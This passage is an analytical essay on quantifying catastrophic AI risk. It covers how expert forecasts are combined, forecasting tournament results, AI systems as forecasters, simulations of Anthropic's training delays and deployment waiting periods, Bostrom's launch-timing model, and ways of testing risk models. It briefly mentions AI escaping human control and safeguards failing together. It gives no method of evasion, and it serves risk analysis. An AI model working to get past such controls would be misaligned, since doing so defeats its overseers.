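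The weights can be very unequal. Suppose the true values fall into one expert's four intervals 1, 8, 9 and 2 times, and into a colleague's 4, 6, 5 and 5 times. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.0009. Even if the colleague's narrower ranges earn twice the score for precision, the first expert gets 99.8% of the weight. This is fair if the test questions resemble the real one. For ransomware they can, because the organisers can ask about last year's incident counts. For an AI system that escapes human control, nobody has a list of comparable quantities with known values, so the organisers have to assume that skill on other questions carries over.

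### Combining the answers

Suppose that three experts put the chance of some well-defined disaster at 1%, 5% and 40%. The simple average is 15.3% and the median, or middle value, is 5%. A less familiar option is to average the odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean:

(1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.071

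Odds of 0.071 correspond to a probability of 0.071/1.071, or 6.6%. The table shows how each method responds when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Estimates | Simple average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 0.7% |

The simple average is right if the decision-maker thinks that one of the three experts understands the situation but has no idea which one. It also prevents two unworried experts from cancelling out a third's warning, but it can let one alarmist dominate the result.

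The median is little affected by a few alarmists, typing errors or people who exaggerate to make a point, and it has done well in practice, as the tournament below shows. But a median of 5% would stay at 5% if the most worried expert moved from 40% to 99%, even if that expert had an excellent reason.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' forecasts are combined. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each expert should double their odds. The geometric mean gives 12.4% whether the experts update before the analyst combines their answers or the analyst updates the combined figure. The simple average gives 22.9% if the experts update first and 26.6% if the analyst combines first. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief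 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, suggests using the geometric mean of odds when experts have studied the same evidence and read it differently. The method's weakness is that a single overconfident sceptic who gives a very low probability can reduce the result almost tenfold, as the last row of the table shows.

A company that had promised to stop at 10% would stop if it used the simple average and continue if it used either of the other methods. Whoever picks the method therefore makes part of the decision, and should pick it before seeing the estimates. The decision-maker should also see all three numbers. Finding out why one expert said 40% is probably more useful than arguing about the formula.

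### The 2022 tournament and how its forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, brought 169 people together for a four-month tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about world politics. Participants were paid for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The two groups' views on AI hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert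 gave 3%.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
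| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did, and green hydrogen to be far cheaper than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that predicts the current trend will continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and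 there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views the most. One of the best they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups' estimates of some severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

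### Newer panels

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because the same people keep answering, FRI can track how their views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time FRI repeated an earlier question, in June 2026.

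The panel's early forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of them with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, expected faster progress than most members did, but still forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening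 by the end of 2027.

Todd chose the comparisons after the fact and used no formal scoring rule, and the misses are not independent, since one fast trend produced most of them. Still, they are in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament. The forecasters did better on AI's social effects than on the technology. Most expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. Panel members also disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts on a hard programming benchmark were low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. For a risk model, such a median is best treated as a cautious guess at what AI will be able to do, and the upper end of the range deserves more attention than it would on other subjects.

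### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people do. The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. The questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, can be answered within months. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each group, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scores the two groups against each other. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the humans did better.

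The best ten bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the best ten, scoring −12.08, which suggests that a large crowd does not necessarily make up for weak members.

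The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has produced a similar result and more dispute. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranks above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction platforms. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel had expected AI to pass that benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

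In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It argues that discussion and updating are what make them good. FRI concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with age. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI models copy market prices, since the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this for 527 entrants and found that none reliably beat the price it had received. The superforecasters' median did not either, so this counts against the benchmark more than against the models. The complaint about old human scores does not apply to the Metaculus results, which also point to near-parity.

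An AI forecaster could fill in the thousands of probabilities in a large risk model in an afternoon, and update them every day. But people who manage risk mostly want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a theft if the company delays training and the chance if it does not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail the best humans. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead. If companies delay training because they have seen something alarming, thefts and accidents could follow delays more often without the delays causing any of them. FRI is testing whether AI forecasters can distinguish correlation from causation in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and see what happens.

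AI systems, like humans, are weak at forecasting progress in AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### From everyday questions to rare catastrophes

In the 2022 data, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The more accurate forecasters were, on average, neither more nor less worried than the rest, which gives governments little basis for using short-term accuracy to decide whose estimates of catastrophe to rely on.

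A few years without a catastrophe would do little to settle which group is right. Suppose the concerned group's 20% probability of catastrophe is spread evenly over the 75 or so years to 2100. That group would then put the chance of getting through any five years safely at 98.5%, and the sceptics would put it above 99.99%. After five safe years, someone who began undecided between the two groups should favour the sceptics by only 50.4% to 49.6%.

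Ordinary scoring rules don't help either. The Brier score, a common one, penalises forecasters by the square of their error. In a year without a disaster, a forecaster who said 3% receives a penalty of 0.0009, and one who said 0.1% receives almost none. Giving a 60% chance to a candidate who then loses an election adds 0.36, as much as the 3% forecast would add over 400 years without a disaster. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about disasters by a factor of 30 and still rank first.

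Good forecasters also learn from short-term questions to lean towards the status quo, because usually little changes. Metaculus tells its own bots to do the same. This habit works well on most subjects, but it has failed on AI and may be wrong for judging its risks. Good calibration on average can hide such failures. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

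### The dispute over extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argue that a trustworthy probability can be based on records of similar cases, as an insurer's is, or on a theory that fits the facts, as an astronomer's estimate of the danger from an asteroid is. Extinction from AI has no similar cases and no such theory, which leaves personal judgement, and nobody can test a forecaster's judgement on extinctions. In their view, stating a guess as a number makes it seem more reliable than it is. They also think that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that the median of experts' estimates is not such a reason.

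Those who favour numbers reply that a decision still depends on an estimate even if nobody states one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. On expected losses alone, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%. A government that declines it on the basis of expected losses is acting as if the chance were lower, and leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder to criticise.

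This reply is correct, but it shows only whether the government has assumed a probability above or below 0.2%. It doesn't help anyone find out whether that assumption is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that neither 0.12% nor 20% should settle a policy by itself. Their argument is much weaker against the probabilities inside a risk model, because forecasters can build a track record on questions such as whether someone will steal a model's weights by next June or whether criminals' success rate will double.

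### Belief and plausibility

Lohn accepts the use of numbers but doubts that a single probability is the right kind of number. One alternative is a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, the lower end can be read as the most you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end as the least you would sell one for. Someone who knows little about the event will leave a wide gap between the two prices.

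The measure that Lohn explains at length comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence. Imagine a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six certainly has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. In general, an expert divides a total of 1 between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*):

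Belief = C  Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Lohn converts these back into a probability with C/(C + N), which ignores *I*. An expert who says "25%" could therefore mean *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance, or *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and almost complete ignorance. More research would barely change the estimate in the first case but could change it greatly in the second. This difference matters to a company deciding whether it would learn anything by delaying.

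The difference also affects how to combine experts' judgements. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign weights of 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, neither has evidence against a catastrophe, so their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and Plausibility is 1. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory weight and rescales the remainder, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the contradictory weight as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

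The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure, which makes sense if both began at even odds and each found separate evidence against a catastrophe. If both had instead begun at 1% and each found separate evidence for a catastrophe, Bayes' rule would combine the same 15% and 20% into 81%. No formula can give the right combined figure without information about what probabilities the experts started from and what evidence they have seen since.

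Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with Belief than with probability. Plausibility is also hard to use in decisions, because when ignorance is large, almost any disaster has a Plausibility close to 1 of happening and also of never happening. Paté-Cornell's Bayesian would add that a spread of probabilities can already express ignorance. Lohn's practical proposal withstands these objections because it needs none of the formulas. It is that officials keep asking for the probability of a harm, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and, separately, that it won't.

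## Simulating what a delay in AI development would achieve

Analysts can estimate what a delay would change by running a model of AI progress with and without the delay and comparing the results. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a useful case because forecasters simulated its main measures within two days.

### The delay and the waiting periods

Anthropic adopted both the six-week pretraining delay and the 14-day wait voluntarily. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially. During the wait, the company may not use its new model to improve later ones. Amodei likens this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

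A rule that delays internal deployment for safety testing has to define what counts as a new model, since developers save many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor and use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The rule would apply to any checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Developers could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang decided against also pausing training, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better methods would accumulate unused during the pause.

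### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. In outline, it works like this:

1. The analyst enters how much computing power a leading company will have for training and for experiments, and how many people will work there.
2. People and AI systems write the code for experiments. The pace of research depends on this labour, on the computing power for experiments, and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running.
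3. Research produces better algorithms, so the same computing power trains a more capable AI model.
4. The more capable AI model writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, which speeds up step 2.

Monte Carlo simulation then turns the uncertain inputs into a range of dates for each milestone. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence comes after that and far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. To simulate a waiting period, the analyst changes step 4 so that each new AI model joins the research only after the wait.

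In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the project's results for Anthropic's measures. The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The waiting periods do more, provided they stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

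| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | |

The two sets of results are consistent, but both come from the same model, so the second is more a check on the calculation than independent evidence.

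### Why a wait buys so little

In a simplified example with invented figures, each new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, and each requires as much work as the company could do in six months at its starting speed. The first model then takes six months, the second four, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.8, so the fourth is ready after 14.4 months.

Now add a two-month wait after each model. The researchers don't stop during the wait. They carry on at the old speed, and in two months they do work that would have taken 1.33 months with the new model. The wait therefore costs them only 0.67 months. In general,

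time lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

The fourth model arrives two months late, after three waits. If all research had stopped for two months each time, it would have arrived six months late. Gould and Bostock attribute the shorter delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

Later milestones slip further because more waits come before them. In the example, the eighth model arrives four months late. By then the company also finishes new models faster than the waits end, so it is working with a model two generations old. With a 14-day wait, the fourth model would be two weeks late and the eighth about a month late. These invented figures are so close to the published ones partly by luck, but the pattern is the same.

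The formula also helps assess the surprisingly small effect of the pretraining delay. Losing two or three days out of 42 implies that the new model, if it had arrived on time, would have made research only 5% to 8% faster during those six weeks. This is believable if the company can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training, and can start the postponed run with better methods than it had in November. The figure would be too low if the new model were a large step forward. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

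The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research. If a model makes research 1.2 times as fast, waiting 60 days to use it sets research back 10 days, and if it doubles the speed, 30 days. The best recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which studied the use of AI in Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. That range is wide for such an important input. Forecasters are also still revising their estimates. The AI Futures Project updated its timelines within two weeks of METR's report, according to *Quickly, There’s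 No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### From days to years

Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain that much time. A comparison of their two simulation runs shows about 1.9 days of delay for each additional day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, which is far from certain, a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months. Amodei's proposal would allow a wait that long because the agency could extend the period, but the initial 60 to 90 days is well short of six months.

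The AI Futures Project had already suggested a longer limit in which companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which contains this proposal, also proposes limiting research directly. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Such a rule can slow progress much more than a waiting period, during which other research continues. It would also cost the companies more, and auditors would need extensive access to check it.

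The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait look like upper limits in one respect, because the simulation starts the wait in January 2027 and applies it to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The published figures are also medians of wide distributions.

### What the dates leave out

The delay of two to three days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it can't show whether Anthropic's decision was right. Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work. If that work stops a foreign agency from stealing the next model, the delay could reduce the risk a great deal while barely changing the date. A company could also gain four months and waste them. The simulation includes neither possibility. It also leaves out the direct benefit of a waiting period, which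 gives testers a chance to find a dangerous flaw before a model starts helping to build its successor.

Another gap concerns rivals. If only Anthropic waits, and OpenAI or a Chinese company reaches the milestone first, the wait does not postpone the first arrival. It may worsen the outcome if the company that overtakes Anthropic is less careful. Lifland and colleagues give a reason to think that a rule for all US companies would slow China too. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This seems right, but it is not a reason to expect China to slow as much as the United States.

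Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, neither three days nor four months would be nearly enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. The simulation can't settle this because it estimates only how much time a measure would provide.

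A small delay might also set a useful precedent. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company practise the technique before having to use it for longer. Amodei expects competitors to copy good practices, and says they have become more interested in a practice after job candidates told them it was their reason for choosing Anthropic. This evidence is anecdotal, and Amodei has an interest in its being true. Still, if a voluntary 14-day wait made a compulsory 90-day wait more likely, that could easily matter more than the two weeks themselves.

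### The criticism of the earlier model

The AI Futures Project's previous model drew strong criticism. It supported the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and it extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, to use a round number, then all the doublings together take

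5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Even an AI limited to one-second tasks would become able to do tasks of any finite length within those 50 months. AI's current abilities should strongly affect such a forecast, but in this version they barely did. titotal also argued that the data were too sparse to justify choosing this curve over others, and objected to people basing life decisions on a rough sketch.

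Lifland replied for the project, acknowledging some of the errors and revising the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can finish a task of any length effectively has an unlimited horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. He added that everyone has to plan on some guess about timing, including people who ignore a rough forecast.

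The critic was right about the model's structure. Lifland's argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but not for setting it at 10% per doubling or starting it now. Progress has still been fast, and Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This doesn't justify the curve, because a badly built model can still produce a roughly correct date.

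Some of these errors matter less for a decision about delay than for a forecast. The analyst subtracts the date in one run from the date in another, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. An error in how strongly AI speeds up AI research still matters, because the waiting period acts on that effect.

### A model of when to launch

The AI Futures model produces dates, but its users must decide whether a later date would be better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead built a model to calculate how long we should wait before launching superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

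The basic version has four variables. People alive today have an average of 40 years left, so their yearly risk of death, m₀, is 1/40. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years and a yearly risk, m₁, of 1/1,400. A launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone. Safety research reduces that probability by a fraction g every year.

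If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the launch increases life expectancy whenever (1 − p₀) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. When waiting is possible, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the result is zero or less, the best time is now. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research saves more expected life than ageing and disease take away. It stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50%. Its last column uses Bostrom's variant in which people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before.

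| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

Someone who expects safety research to progress either very slowly or very quickly should launch early, because waiting would achieve little in the first case and would soon achieve enough in the second. Someone who expects a rate in between should wait longer. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and raising it from 1% to 10% moves the recommended launch from today to the middle of the next decade. For someone who discounts later years by 3%, the same increase instead shortens the wait from 29 years to 11.

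The same assumption about safety progress can be used to estimate how much the simulated delays would reduce risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and Gould and Bostock's 126 days are available for safety research. If that research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the delay lowers it to 19.3%. If it reduces the risk by 50% a year, the delay lowers it to 15.7%. Most people would think either reduction worth having if it only meant waiting four months, but they might disagree about whether it justified falling behind a rival.

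Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers will probably make the fastest progress when they can first study the actual system, before they run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for just under four months, at 25% for the following year and at 5% after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending exactly when the rate drops to 5%. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day wait is better timed than its pretraining delay, because the wait begins when there is a new model to examine.

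Bostrom therefore disagrees with Lifland's call to pause as soon as possible. An early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, or push the work towards less careful developers. He is more favourable to a leading company pausing to take precautions while it is ahead, since this needs no new enforcement body and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But today's short leads leave little time for such a pause.

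### Whose lives count

The formula counts only people who are alive now, so human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone living. This choice affects the answer at least as much as the rate of safety progress does. A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the results for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. The same reader found an error in the paper. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, its table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

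Several critics objected to the moral framework. Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter thought the framework practically determined the conclusion, since the living should obviously gamble if only they matter and only AI can save them from death. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality.

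Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this view as the whole of ethics, but that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated moral position implies. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. This is true, but it doesn't follow that present citizens would be indifferent to extinction, and the recalculation shows that a little concern for the future is enough to change the result.

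Bostrom also clarified that the 97% figure means only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is "acceptable". Those assumptions leave out how the gains and losses are distributed. A reader had tested the figure by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and would give the other 3% their 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the numbers are equal. The paper states that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

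Bostrom accepts that if anti-ageing medicine advanced without superintelligence, the best date to launch superintelligence could be considerably later, and he calculates what would happen if death rates fell. But as one commenter complained, he never estimates how likely such an advance is over the next few decades. The case for hurrying depends on that probability being low, because people who could expect to live for centuries anyway would have much less reason to accept a 19% chance of extinction.

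## Testing whether a model can be relied on

A risk model can produce a figure even when it is unreliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as its purpose requires, so a model need not be perfectly accurate. A model of cyberattacks may be precise enough to show which defence to fund first but far too imprecise to show that a release is safe. Analysts therefore need to know what decision a model is for before they test it.

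Anyone testing a model can start by varying its inputs, then vary its structure, then look for steps that could fail together. These checks need little beyond the model itself. It is harder to compare its results with real outcomes and to ask what it leaves out, because both need outside evidence.

### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. In the invented ransomware example, gangs with AI cause an expected loss of $432 million a year. Suppose that a company would hold back its AI if the figure exceeded $1 billion. Doubling any one of the four factors, such as the number of gangs, gives $864 million, so a release looks acceptable. But if every factor is really just 25% higher than estimated, the loss is 1.25⁴, or 2.4, times as high, which comes to $1.05 billion. An analyst who changes one input at a time will miss this.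 Such an error is quite likely, since an expert who underestimates AI's skill will probably underestimate all four factors.

If changing an input within the range experts consider plausible changes the decision, that is a reason to worry. An error in an input matters less if the result hardly responds to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that conclusions about AI risk can be unstable in the first way when data are sparse. They also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when the estimates change.

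A model that responds too little to changes in its inputs may also be unreliable. For example, the forecast from the AI Futures Project's earlier model barely depended on AI's current abilities. Better data on those abilities would not have helped, because the fault was in the equations.

### Varying the structure

A model's structure is its choice of factors and the links between them. The ransomware formula has no link between the success rate and the number of gangs. If AI makes attempts 1.5 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the formula gives 1.5 times the loss. But if the higher takings attract new gangs in proportion, the loss rises to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its original level. Varying the success rate in the formula would not reveal this effect.

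*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) explains why errors in a model's structure are harder to handle than wrong inputs. An analyst can give an uncertain input a range because it is a number, but a structure is a whole function, and it is unclear how to spread probabilities over all the functions that might be right. In the Butterfly Effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. The paper describes a "Hawkmoth Effect", in which a slight error in the equations does the same even if the starting conditions are perfect.

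Their mathematics concerns complex systems that change over time, such as the weather, and does not apply directly to a fault tree. It is a better warning for models in which AI speeds up AI research. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five months, that length grows about a thousandfold in 50 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, as in one version of the earlier AI Futures model, the length becomes infinite in the same period.

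Analysts can test a model's structure by building several models on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where weighting models by their predictive skill has produced well-calibrated probabilities. They expect agreement between different models to increase confidence. Thompson and Smith doubt that a collection of imperfect models represents the range of possible futures. Their objection is stronger for AI catastrophes, because there is no long record of forecasts from which to estimate the weights. Agreement is also weak evidence if the same people built all the models from the same benchmarks. Disagreement is more informative. If two equally defensible structures lead to different decisions, neither is reliable enough to determine the choice, and analysts should look for the assumption that causes the difference.

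### Steps that fail together

Suppose that an AI company has five safeguards and that each fails to stop a dangerous request 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with a probability of 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a fault in the login system that controls all five, defeats them all 1% of the time. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.01

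or about once in 100, a thousand times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the company improved every safeguard so that it failed only 1% of the time on its own, the independent part would shrink to one in ten billion, but the total would stay at about one in 100.

Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, since each would seem to fail about 11% of the time instead of 10%. Testers would have to attack the whole system, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. It is usually quicker to search the diagram for a cause that appears under several branches, such as a shared password, a shared monitoring service or an AI model that does the work and also checks it.

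Methods for common-cause failures are about 50 years old. Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment* lists them among the techniques that came out of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study or were inspired by it. Yet Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The obstacle is partly the amount of work, since five factors form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten factors form 45.

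Errors in the estimates can also share a cause. When analysts use a language model to simulate experts, as the SaferAI team did for most of its cyber scenarios, they rely on one AI system to estimate what similar systems can do. Jackson and colleagues call this circular. If the language model overestimates or underestimates AI's abilities, its estimates for every step may be wrong in the same direction.

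### Comparing estimates with outcomes

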